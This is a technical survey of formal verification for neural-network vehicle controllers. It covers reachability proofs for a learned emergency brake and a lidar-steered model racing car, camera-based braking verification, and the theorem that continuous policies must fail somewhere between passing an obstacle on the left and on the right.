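Tran and colleagues first compared methods on a small starting set, from 97 to 97.5 m and 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. Interval arithmetic and an older method based on polyhedra both gave uselessly wide sets after only two steps. Polyhedra describe the shape of each set accurately, but the older method keeps the sets of forces and speeds separate, so it has to pair every force with every speed before the conversion network.

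The exact star method followed 50 steps in 831 seconds. A faster version draws a box around all the stars at the end of each step and continues from the box. It took 104 seconds, with almost no error for the first 45 steps and very little in the last five. The box discards the relationship between distance and speed, but within each step the command still depends on both. For this car, preserving the relationship between state and command evidently matters far more than preserving the one between distance and speed.

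To find the safe starting conditions, they then raised the starting speed in each 10 m band of distances until the analysis could no longer prove 50 safe steps. The last column below applies their formula for the full-braking distance, v²/25, to the near end of each band.

| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Highest speed at which full braking stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 m | 4 m/s | 15 m/s |
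| 30 to 40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50 to 60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70 to 80 m | 21 m/s | 41 m/s |
| 90 to 100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

The gap is large, probably because the safety condition is strict, the analysis over-approximates, and the reward penalises early stops, which makes the policy brake gently. Tran and colleagues report no counterexamples above these speeds, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes. The proof does not cover the fastest training episodes, which started at up to 27.8 m/s.

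The horizon is a bigger limitation, because fifty steps last 3.3 seconds and the test run took 8.5 seconds to stop. The proof shows that full braking at any point in those 3.3 seconds would still prevent a collision. That would be a good basis for handing over to a simple emergency brake, but it does not prove that the learned controller stops the car.

### Coast or brake

Suppose the controller in the small example can only coast or brake at 4 m/s². If an open-loop check proves that it brakes at every speed from 9 to 11 m/s, the speed range one second later is exactly 5 to 7 m/s. The command is the same at every speed in the starting range, so treating speed and command as independent adds no error.

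If both commands are possible, the analysis has to follow two ranges, 5 to 7 and 9 to 11 m/s, and each may split again. After k steps there are up to 2ᵏ command sequences, which is 1,024 after ten steps and about 10¹⁵ after fifty. Some sequences lead to the same speed range, because speed depends only on how many times the car has braked, so ten steps give at most eleven speed ranges. These sequences can still differ in distance, since a car that brakes first and coasts later travels less far than one that coasts first and brakes later.

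Continuous actions thus mainly make it hard to track how the command depends on the state, while discrete actions mainly increase the number of branches, though both problems can occur with either kind of action. The exact star method branches at the ReLU units, and the number of stars for the brake grew over time. A discrete analysis can lose the dependence between state and command. If the controller brakes above 10 m/s and coasts otherwise, the true next ranges are 6 to 7 and 9 to 10 m/s, half as wide as the ranges computed above.

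Merging branches loses more precision when commands are discrete. If one branch gives speeds of 5 to 7 m/s and another gives 9 to 11 m/s, a single interval covering both also includes the speeds between 7 and 9 m/s, which neither branch produces. With a continuous policy, the ranges on either side of a split meet, which is probably one reason the box method lost so little precision.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four closed-loop verification tools on twelve problems, including a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft that can issue nine different advisories. At each step, the tool CROWN-Reach bounds the network's scores and checks that only one advisory is possible. The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, which could produce up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences in ten steps. To avoid this branching, the teams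 that attempted the problem fixed a rule for the pilot, such as always choosing the middle acceleration. Each check then took less than half a second, but a proof for one rule doesn't cover a pilot who varies the response. Two of the tools, CORA and JuliaReach, had no built-in support for this kind of controller, so their developers had to write special algorithms for it.

### When the policy draws its command at random

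If a policy trained with PPO keeps drawing commands at random after training, a proof has to bound the probability of a crash. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) derives such bounds for policies with a finite list of commands.

They group similar states into polyhedra and compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each command within each group. They split any group whose bounds are too far apart. They then follow every command from every group and assume the most dangerous probabilities that the bounds allow. This network of states, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities, is called an *interval Markov decision process*. For example, suppose a car crashes only if it coasts three times in a row, and the probability of coasting is between 1 and 5 per cent in every state along the way. The crash probability is then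 at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and could be as low as 1 in a million.

One test case is a cruise controller that either accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². Its car starts at 26 to 32 m/s, 3 to 10 m behind another car travelling at 28 m/s. The tightest analysis took 152 minutes and gave an upper bound of 3.1 per cent on the probability of a collision within seven steps. A coarser analysis took 29 minutes and gave a bound of 62 per cent, which is high mostly because the analysis was imprecise.

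They could check only about seven steps within three hours, which covers a very short drive. From 3 m behind at 32 m/s, even constant braking ends in a collision after about 0.84 seconds. A bound of 3.1 per cent over all the starting states can therefore hold only if the seven steps take less time than that.

The method needs a finite number of next states, so it does not apply directly to a policy that draws its braking force from a Gaussian. An engineer could divide the brake's range into intervals and bound the probability of each, but the analysis would then have to follow a branch for every interval and track a range of commands within each branch.

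### How far the tools have come

Tran and colleagues also analysed cruise controllers with continuous commands. In their scenario, the car ahead, about 80 to 100 m away, suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the controlled car has to keep a distance of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. For a network with five layers of 20 neurons, they divided the leading car's starting positions into ten slices and proved all ten safe in a total of about 51 minutes. In the 2026 comparison, all four tools proved the same property for a controller of that size, over the whole range at once, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The hardware differed, but that can't explain a speedup of roughly a thousand times or more.

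Tran and colleagues had more difficulty with larger networks. With ten layers, five of the ten slices were inconclusive. Random simulations found no violations in those slices, so the inconclusive results were probably due to over-approximation rather than real violations.

Vehicles with more state variables are still difficult to verify. The comparison includes a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the same hidden layer sizes as MonoRace's. The quadrotor must climb to a set height within five seconds and stay there. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the vehicle, took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models, but proved it only for a much smaller starting set. This controller acts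 ten times a second, so five seconds of flight takes 50 steps, compared with 2,500 for MonoRace.

None of the tools could verify a spacecraft docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. That may be only part of the reason, because the set CORA computed also grew out of control. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

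How a controller was trained also affects how hard it is to verify. For a wheeled robot driving around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the middle of a range, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials and leaves the rest of the analysis unchanged. On two simulated oscillators, the Taylor version failed after 17 and 21 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version completed the proof. The benefit for cars may be small. On a cruise controller with tanh units, Chebyshev polynomials allowed a starting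 set only 5 per cent wider, and on a ReLU controller they made no difference.

### Controllers that act continuously

Most digital controllers hold each command until the next update. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) models this by adding the command to the vehicle's state as a variable that stays constant between updates. The method alternates between bounding the network's command and tracking the vehicle's motion until the next update.

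Some analyses instead assume that the command changes continuously with the state. In the small example, the speed then falls at a rate of 0.4v. *immrax* (2024) describes a tool that treats the lower and upper limits of a range as the state of a single, larger system, so one trajectory of that system bounds every trajectory of the vehicle. These bounds are again too wide if the calculation loses the dependence of the command on the speed. When each limit falls at the rate computed from the other limit, the width grows from 2 to 2.98 m/s in the first second, whereas it shrinks to 1.34 m/s when each rate is computed from the limit's own speed. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) keeps the dependence by putting linear bounds on the network into the equations for the limits.

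Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on whether it holds each command between updates or updates it continuously. In the 2026 comparison, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, the same controller fails, and immrax found a counterexample.

Faster updates usually improve control but make verification harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measures both effects on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the loop has only those two state variables, plus two variables for variation in the images. The paper divides the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculates which cells the aircraft can start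 from and be certain to stay on the runway.

With one command a second, the analysis verified 90 per cent of the cells. The share fell to 76 per cent at ten commands a second and to zero at a hundred. In a hundredth of a second, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course moves less than 1 cm sideways, but each cell is at least 15 cm wide. Whenever the aircraft might cross into a neighbouring cell, the analysis must assume it could be anywhere in that cell, and at a hundred commands a second this happens too often.

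Their alternative assumes continuous steering. They fit a linear formula to the network's command around each cell and add an error range, as in the repaired braking example. They then follow the aircraft continuously through a longer step and round to cells only at the end. This verified 83 per cent of the cells. They present it as the first method for neural controllers that act continuously, although *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) had already applied interval methods to such systems.

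The error ranges behind the 83 per cent figure come from comparing the formula with the network at sampled points, so a verification tool still has to prove that they hold everywhere. In a first round of checks, a few cells had errors about 5 per cent larger than assumed, and the team widened all the ranges by 10 per cent. The tools ran out of time or crashed on around 80 per cent of the cells, even with a 12-hour limit, so most of the ranges remain unproved.

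## A model racing car steered from laser range readings

The learned brake received its exact distance and speed. A vehicle that relies on sensor readings is harder to verify, because the proof needs a model of the sensor as well as the vehicle. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) attempted such a proof for a one-tenth-scale racing car and then ran the same controllers in a real hallway.

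### The car and its controllers

The car, an F1/10, drives down a hallway, makes a 90-degree right turn and continues into the next hallway. Its only sensor is a lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along a fan of laser rays. Ten times a second, a network turns these distances into a steering angle δ between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle is constant, so the speed v settles at about 2.4 m/s. The position (x, y) and heading θ follow a standard model for cars with front steering:

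$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta$$

Here 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. At full steering lock the car follows a circle of radius 1.7 m, so a 90-degree turn takes at least 1.1 seconds, or about 11 steering decisions. The model leaves out sideways slip, which is small at this speed.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the controllers with DDPG and TD3. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh units. The reward at each step is 10 − 0.05δ², where δ is the steering angle, and a crash subtracts 100 points. With δ in degrees, the penalty at full lock is 11.25 points, more than the 10 points for surviving the step. The penalty was meant to produce smooth steering that would be easier to verify. It does not apply in turns, where it could have trapped training in a poor local optimum.

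The safety property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, or 70 steering decisions, from every starting position in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to take the corner and get about halfway along the next hallway.

### Turning the network into differential equations

The proofs use a tool called Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, built around a property of the tanh function. If a unit receives the input z, its output tanh(z) is the value at t = 1 of the solution to

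$$\frac{dg}{dt}=z\,(1-g^2),\qquad g(0)=0$$

The "time" t is artificial and unrelated to the car's clock. If z ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, following all the solutions from t = 0 to t = 1 gives outputs from 0.38 to 0.54.

Verisig uses this to rewrite the network as a *hybrid system*, a model that jumps between modes according to set rules, with each mode having its own differential equations. Each layer becomes a mode. When t reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer's mode, computes the new inputs as weighted sums of the old outputs, and resets every g and the artificial clock to zero. The car's clock stops while the network computes. After the last layer, the steering angle goes into the car's equations, which run for a tenth of a second until the next decision.

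Because the network and the car are now a single hybrid system, Verisig can pass them to Flow\*, an existing tool for such systems that encloses the reachable states in Taylor models. In tests, Verisig's computation time grew linearly with the number of layers in the network, while that of a competing method based on integer programming grew exponentially.

### Rays that can hit either of two walls

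If a wall is at perpendicular distance d and a ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, the sensor model gives a reading of d/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.3 m, but if the car's heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way, the reading can be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.8 m. The same uncertainty changes the reading of a ray that meets the wall head-on by about a tenth of a millimetre. A small uncertainty in the car's state can therefore cause a large uncertainty in the network's inputs when rays are nearly parallel to a wall.

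Corners cause a different problem because a ray aimed near one could hit either of two walls. Suppose the car is in the middle of a hallway 1.5 m wide, 1 m before the inner corner of the turn. A ray aimed just short of the corner hits the wall beside it and reads about 1.25 m. A ray that barely clears the corner continues to the far wall of the next hallway and reads about 3.1 m. If the analysis tracks a set of positions from which the ray could hit either wall, it has to split the set and follow each case separately. Other rays can split these cases again, and Ivanov and colleagues found that the complexity of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays.

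The analysis branches much as it did for the car that could only coast or brake, even though the steering command is a real number and the network's output changes smoothly with its inputs. The branches come from the sensor, because a tiny sideways movement of the car can make a reading jump by almost 2 m. These jumps also mean that the controller is not a continuous function of the car's position.

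Limiting the car to a finite list of steering angles would keep these branches and add more. In the Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues also verified a simulated quadrotor that chooses among eight commands. Verifying only 30 steps took 11 to 59 minutes for each of 16 starting regions. They judged the quadrotor harder to verify than a car that drives up a hill using continuous actions, and attributed the difference to the discrete commands.

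### Which controllers passed

To limit the over-approximation, Ivanov and colleagues divided the 20 cm strip into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and verified each slice separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and stopped after ten hours on the thinnest ones. The table gives the results for the twelve controllers that use 21 rays, and the number of safe runs out of ten in the real hallway before and after the team covered most of its reflective surfaces.

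| Controller | Slice width | Average time per slice | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 h | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 1.6 h | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | Not finished | | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 4.7 h | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 h | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | Not finished | | 9 | 0 |
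| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 h | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 2.2 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 2.4 h | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 6.4 h | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 5.9 h | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 h | 9 | 9 |

Four other TD3 controllers used more rays. Verification took about 3.3 hours per slice for one with 41 rays and 64 units per layer, but two of its 100 slices were still running after 24 hours, so its proof has gaps. Verification did not finish for the other 41-ray controller or for either 61-ray controller. It finished for 11 of the 16 set-ups, counting the one with gaps. A full scan from this lidar has 1,081 rays, about 26 times as many as in the largest set-up that Verisig could handle.

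The network was responsible for only a small part of the cost. Ivanov and colleagues put its share at roughly 10 per cent of the total time, and in individual set-ups it ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. The rest went on the car and its sensor. Even a tool that analysed the network instantly would therefore have saved at most a fifth of the time. In the preprint of the study, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) single out the sensor model as the harder part. (The preprint also has slightly different results, with 8 finished set-ups and 54 safe TD3 runs in the uncovered hallway instead of 50.)

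### From the model to a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, meaning the car did not hit a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Two DDPG controllers that had passed verification were safe in only 0 of 10 and 2 of 10 uncovered runs.

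The proofs are valid, but they assume that every ray gives the true distance to the wall it hits. A shiny surface can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, which then reports nothing within range. In the uncovered hallway, this happened to several rays at once, so the controller received scans showing gaps where there were walls. The proofs do not cover the controller's behaviour on such scans.

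Some rays failed even in the covered hallway, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes there to these faults. They parked the car at a known position and compared its readings with the model's predictions. More than 90 per cent of the rays that were not reflected were within 5 cm. That is good accuracy for a lidar, but the sensor model has no error term, so the proof does not cover even these ordinary errors.

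The paper concludes that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance when few rays are reflected. The results support the weaker claim that controllers proved safe in the model were usually safe in a hallway that resembled it. The ten controllers that passed verification were safe in 90 of 100 runs in the covered hallway, and the two that did not were safe in 19 of 20. In the uncovered hallway, the DDPG controllers that passed were safe in 14 of 40 runs, and those that did not were safe in 8 of 20. The training algorithm predicted performance in the uncovered hallway much better than verification did.

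Simulating a realistic fault would have given a useful warning. Ivanov and colleagues repeated their simulations for four of the controllers with five rays randomly missing near the turn. The two DDPG controllers were safe in 24 and 51 per cent of these, and the two TD3 controllers in 75 and 83 per cent. In the uncovered hallway, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their 10 runs. However, they could not train a controller that coped with the fault, even with varied starting conditions and added measurement noise. A reflection can change a reading by several metres, far more than ordinary noise does.

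### Smooth networks and sensitive ones

Ivanov and colleagues remark that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. All three TD3 controllers with 128 units per layer passed verification with slices of 0.5 cm, while verification of one DDPG controller with 64 units did not finish even with slices of 0.1 cm.

A rough calculation shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose that, for a small set of possible positions, one network's steering command varies by 0.1 degrees and another's by 3 degrees. After a tenth of a second at 2.4 m/s, the range of possible headings has grown by about 0.05 degrees for the first network and 1.6 degrees for the second. A second later, this has widened the range of possible positions by about 0.2 cm for the first and 7 cm for the second. The wider range of positions produces a wider range of laser readings, more rays that could hit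 either of two walls, and an even wider range of steering commands at the next decision.

"Easier" here means that the analysis succeeded with thicker slices, and so with more uncertainty about the starting position. Easier networks did not always take less computation. The first TD3 controller with 128 units was easier than the first DDPG controller with 64 units, but it needed 40 slices at 6.4 hours each, or about 255 hours, while the DDPG controller needed 100 slices at 1.1 hours each, or about 115 hours.

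The slice width is also a poor predictor of how a controller responds to faults. The second DDPG controller with 64 units passed with slices of 0.5 cm, like the TD3 controllers, but crashed in eight of its ten uncovered runs. A network can respond gently to small changes in its readings, which helps the proof, and still steer into a wall when several readings jump to the maximum range, a fault missing from the sensor model.

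### Proving any track from five pieces

A proof that covers 7 seconds and one corner is of limited use on a racetrack. Extending it directly would take a great deal of computation, because the over-approximation and the number of branches both grow over time. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the track into five types of segment: straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns.

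Each segment has an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in an exit region also lies in the entry region of whatever segment comes next.

Together these guarantee that the car can complete any sequence of the five segments, of any length. An algorithm proposes the regions by simulating the trained controllers and enlarging the boxes until they are consistent with every simulated run. The resulting entry region is small. The car must be between 0.75 and 0.83 m from the left wall, within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and travelling at 2.4 m/s.

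This also makes training easier. Single networks trained on a whole track never completed a lap, whereas separate networks for the different turns did well. But the car can't observe which segment it is in, so other networks predict the segment from the lidar readings and select the steering network to match. These predictions are sometimes wrong when the car is far from a turn. The proof covers the steering and the prediction together, so these errors are included. The combined controller still outputs a real-valued steering angle, but it also makes discrete choices, which add branches to the analysis.

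The controller acts only ten times a second, so the car may be up to 24 cm into a new segment before the controller can respond. Allowing for this delay required 1,000 separate analyses for each type of turn, averaging 5.8 to 12.2 hours each depending on the turn. Without it, 20 analyses of two to three hours would have been enough. For a 90-degree right turn, the delay increased the total computation roughly 130 times. All four turns together took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on the team's 80-core machine with every core busy. The networks accounted for only about 5 per cent of that computation.

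A straight segment can be any length, so it requires a proof by induction. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car moves forward, stays within safe limits, and keeps returning to a smaller set of states within them. They did not require it to stay in the smaller set, because a car pointing slightly to the right will drift a little before the controller corrects it. The proof extends the guarantee to longer drives, but not to reflective surfaces, since the whole study used a simulated car with 21 perfect laser rays.

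### Putting the faults into the model

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) addresses the reflections using lidar recordings from the original hallway experiments. It keeps the geometric sensor model and adds a learned model of its faults. A reflected ray jumps to the maximum range, whereas a generative network's output changes smoothly with the car's position. If such a network modeled the faults, it would also produce the values in between, and verification would have to cover readings that never occur.

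They instead use a classifier that predicts, from the car's state and the ideal scan, which rays will be reflected. The model replaces those readings with the maximum range. They judge the result by how closely the steering for modelled scans matches the steering for real ones. If the model places a fault on a neighbouring ray, the steering may hardly change, even though the two scans differ considerably when compared reading by reading.

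Waite and colleagues add a network that converts faulty scans back into ideal ones, so the steering network trained in simulation can stay unchanged. Using Verisig, they proved that the modified car navigates safely under the modelled faults. The proof therefore covers conditions much closer to those that caused the crashes. The guarantee now depends on how well the classifier predicts reflections, which may differ in a hallway with other surfaces. The proof does not include the measured error of the fault model, but they plan to add it.

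### Controllers that see through a camera

Cameras are harder to model than laser range sensors because no short formula gives every pixel from the car's position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, with a controller trained by DDPG. A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image. The controller uses this estimate and the car's true speed to output a braking command 20 times a second.

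For verification, an image generator replaces the camera, as in the taxiing-aircraft analysis by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues. The generator takes the car's distance and speed, plus a few extra numbers that represent variation between images. The verifier computes bounds on all the images the generator could produce, then on the distance estimates, the braking commands and the next states.

In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak applied this approach to braking with greyscale images. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their method left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them using the same generator.

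| Images | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The procedure first looks for a crash by simulating runs from many starting states in each cell. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards and splits the cell where the bounds are too loose. For cells that remain undecided, it works backwards from the unsafe states to show that the sets computed so far cannot lead to them. This backward step decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe greyscale cells. In the colour version, almost all the undecided cells were ones the procedure had not yet reached.

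More than a third of the cells are unsafe, meaning that at least one simulated run from the cell fails. A better controller might not have prevented all of these failures, because even full braking (about 7.9 m/s² in this model) might come too late from some starting points.

The greyscale generator is a generative adversarial network that represents variation through extra inputs. These are random numbers with no physical meaning, so it is unclear which real conditions a proof covers. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. It has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour generator, and reproduces unseen images more accurately. The verifier lets these conditions change independently at every step, which makes a proof stronger, but a crash found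 this way might depend on lighting that changes 20 times a second.

As with the model car, the guarantee applies to the modelled sensor. All the images come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues did not formally bound the difference between the generator and the camera it replaces. They measured the generator's accuracy on sample images, much as the earlier team checked its lidar model with a parked car.

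The choice of perception network also involves a trade-off between accuracy and verification speed. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network, a common design for images, but only 10 with the larger attention-based network from the original benchmark. The larger network's distance estimates were off by 0.17 m on average, and the smaller network's by 0.38 m. The colour results in the table use the smaller network.

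## An obstacle in the middle of the road: where smooth steering must fail

The model racing car had only one way to go at each corner, but a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of a straight road can pass it on the left or the right, and both may be equally good. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if a continuous policy passes on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, it hits the obstacle from some position in between. The collision results from the policy being continuous, not from the actions being continuous, since a policy that outputs real-valued steering commands can still jump from left to right.

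### The crash between left and right

Suppose the car drives forward at constant speed towards an obstacle a distance D ahead. Let p be the car's starting sideways position, with 0 in the middle of the road and positive values to the left, and let Y(p) be its sideways position when it reaches the obstacle. The car crashes if Y(p) is between −1 and 1 m, a range that accounts for the car's width.

With a continuous policy, a slightly different start leads to slightly different steering and a slightly different path, so Y changes without jumps as p changes. Say the car passes on the left from a start at a, so that Y(a) > 1, and on the right from a start at b, so that Y(b) < −1. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes two values also takes every value between them. There is therefore a start c between a and b with

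$$Y(c)=0$$

If the car starts at c, it hits the middle of the obstacle. It also ends within 1 m of the middle from starting positions very close to c, so the failing positions form a band, not just a single point.

The band can be very narrow. Suppose the policy sets the car's direction of travel directly, turning it away from the middle by 0.3 rad for each metre of sideways offset, up to a limit of 0.3 rad. For small angles, the offset then grows exponentially with distance until it reaches 1 m:

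$$Y(p)\approx p\,e^{0.3D}$$

From 20 m away, the offset grows about 400-fold, and the car crashes only if it starts within 2.5 mm of the middle. From 10 m away, the offset grows 20-fold, and the car crashes if it starts within 5 cm of the middle.

### The general theorems

Zou and colleagues extend the argument to more dimensions using closed loops. A loop around an obstacle, like a rubber band around a post, cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. They call a set of states *contractible* if every loop in it can shrink to a point without passing through an unsafe state.

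The central lemma applies when the policy and the vehicle's motion are both continuous, with a limit on how steeply they change. From every start, the vehicle must also stay safe and be in the goal region at a fixed time T, and the goal region must be contractible. Any loop of reachable states can then be carried forward to time T by moving each point as the vehicle would. The loop never tears or touches the obstacle, and it ends in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. So the set of all states the vehicle reaches, each paired with its time, is contractible too.

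Two theorems follow. First, no continuous policy can reproduce the best routes from different starts if those routes pass the obstacle on both sides, so that some loop of reachable states cannot be shrunk to a point. Second, if the starts themselves surround the obstacle and the goal region is contractible, no continuous policy can reach the goal safely from every start.

Only the first theorem applies on the road, because the starting positions lie in front of the obstacle rather than all around it. A continuous policy that always passes on the left is safe there, as Zou and colleagues illustrate, but it takes a longer route from starts on the right. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that a safe policy must jump whenever the obstacle-free space has a hole in it. The second theorem does apply to a robot that may start anywhere around a pillar.

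The vehicle's physical limits can also rule out passing on one side. In the example above, the car can move sideways by at most about 0.3 m for each metre forward, or 1.5 m over the last 5 m. A car that is 5 m from the obstacle and 0.6 m to the left or right of the middle can therefore pass only on the side it is already on. A car exactly in the middle could pass on either side, but any continuous policy that avoids a crash from both outer positions crashes from some starting position between them.

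Control theorists knew the central idea long before Zou and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to identify this mechanism. In 1999, Sontag illustrated it in *Stability and Stabilization* with a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a cat. Somewhere the dog must make a discontinuous decision, which Sontag traced to a general theorem by the mathematician John Milnor. Zou and colleagues add the link to reinforcement learning, where most methods use continuous networks without regard to the consequences.

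### What stopping, memory and randomness change

The proof requires the vehicle's later position to depend continuously on its start. This still holds if the command updates only ten times a second, provided each update also varies continuously with the start. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) proves a related limit on continuous policies that control a vehicle's orientation or pose in steps.

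A jump in the sensor reading breaks the condition, as it did for the model racing car when a laser ray passed a corner. This helps little, because the locations of the jumps depend on the layout of the walls, not on where the car has to choose a side.

The deadline matters more, because without one, a car that is free to slow down could stop in front of the obstacle. A continuous policy could brake harder the closer the car is to the middle of the road. From some starting position the car would then never get past, and from nearby positions it would take a very long time, but it would not crash. *Lyapunov based dynamic controller designs for reach-and-avoid problems* (2024) describes a hand-designed continuous controller whose guarantee for one obstacle has to exclude starting positions on the direct line through the obstacle. With several obstacles, avoiding one can put the vehicle on the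 direct line through the next, so the set of starting positions from which it gets stuck is not always thin and can be large.

Memory helps only if the stored value can jump, as a stored choice of "left" or "right" does when it switches from one to the other. If a network begins every drive with the same stored numbers and updates them smoothly, those numbers are just extra state variables. The arrival position still depends continuously on the start, so a policy that passes the obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others must still fail from at least one start. A clock input is no help, for the same reason, although Sontag notes that smooth commands that vary with time can overcome similar obstructions in other control problems.

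Randomness in the policy spreads the risk of a crash over more starting positions. For any fixed sequence of random draws, a Gaussian policy's command is still a continuous function of the state, so some start still fails. A different sequence moves the band of failing starts. In the 20 m example, ignoring the steering limit, random changes of direction would shift the 5 mm band without narrowing it. No start would be certain to fail, but a car starting at a random position would crash about as often as before.

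### Two simulated tasks and a warehouse robot

Zou and colleagues trained policies on two simulated driving tasks. In *Bypass*, a stationary obstacle blocks the car's intended path. In *Encounter*, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car can either accelerate and go first or slow down and yield. A response between the two is dangerous because the vehicles may arrive together.

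They compared their own method, MUPO (multimodal policy optimisation), with SAC and with DSAC, a variant of SAC whose critic estimates the distribution of returns instead of their average. In ordinary evaluation, DSAC earned about as much reward as MUPO and seemed just as safe. But when they plotted commands against starting positions, they found that all three policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side, while near the middle SAC and DSAC blended the two commands and drove straight on.

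They then simulated complete drives from starts at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 m. MUPO switched sides within these 2 cm. DSAC's steering changed smoothly from one start to the next, and the policy violated the safety constraint.

A continuous policy that always passed on the left could have been safe in Bypass, but DSAC learned to pass on both sides. The rewards may explain why. In the 20 m example, the failing band covers about one start in 700 on a road 3.5 m wide. If passing on the wrong side loses 1 point and half the starts would require it, the one-sided policy loses half a point on average. It would score better only if a crash reduced the score by more than about 350 points.

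The physical test used a Geekplus M200, a warehouse robot, which drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started on either side but hit it when it started in the centre. With MUPO's policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested. The paper does not report the number of runs, so the test shows that the failure can happen on a real machine but not how often.

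### Why random tests miss the failure

Zou and colleagues attribute the lack of earlier reports to random testing, which can easily miss the failing starts because they make up a very small part of the state space. If one start in 700 fails, a hundred random tests have only about a 13 per cent chance of including a crash.

Training can also miss such failures, because it maximises average reward. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) proves that neural networks can converge to an optimal rule with jumps, provided that the optimally controlled state lands on the jump points with probability zero. A continuous network can therefore come close to the best average reward and still fail from at least one starting state.

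Failures may also be more common in real driving than in random testing. A car that keeps to the middle of its path does not approach an obstacle from a random sideways position. If the obstacle is also in the middle, as in Bypass, following the path well brings the car towards the failing band.

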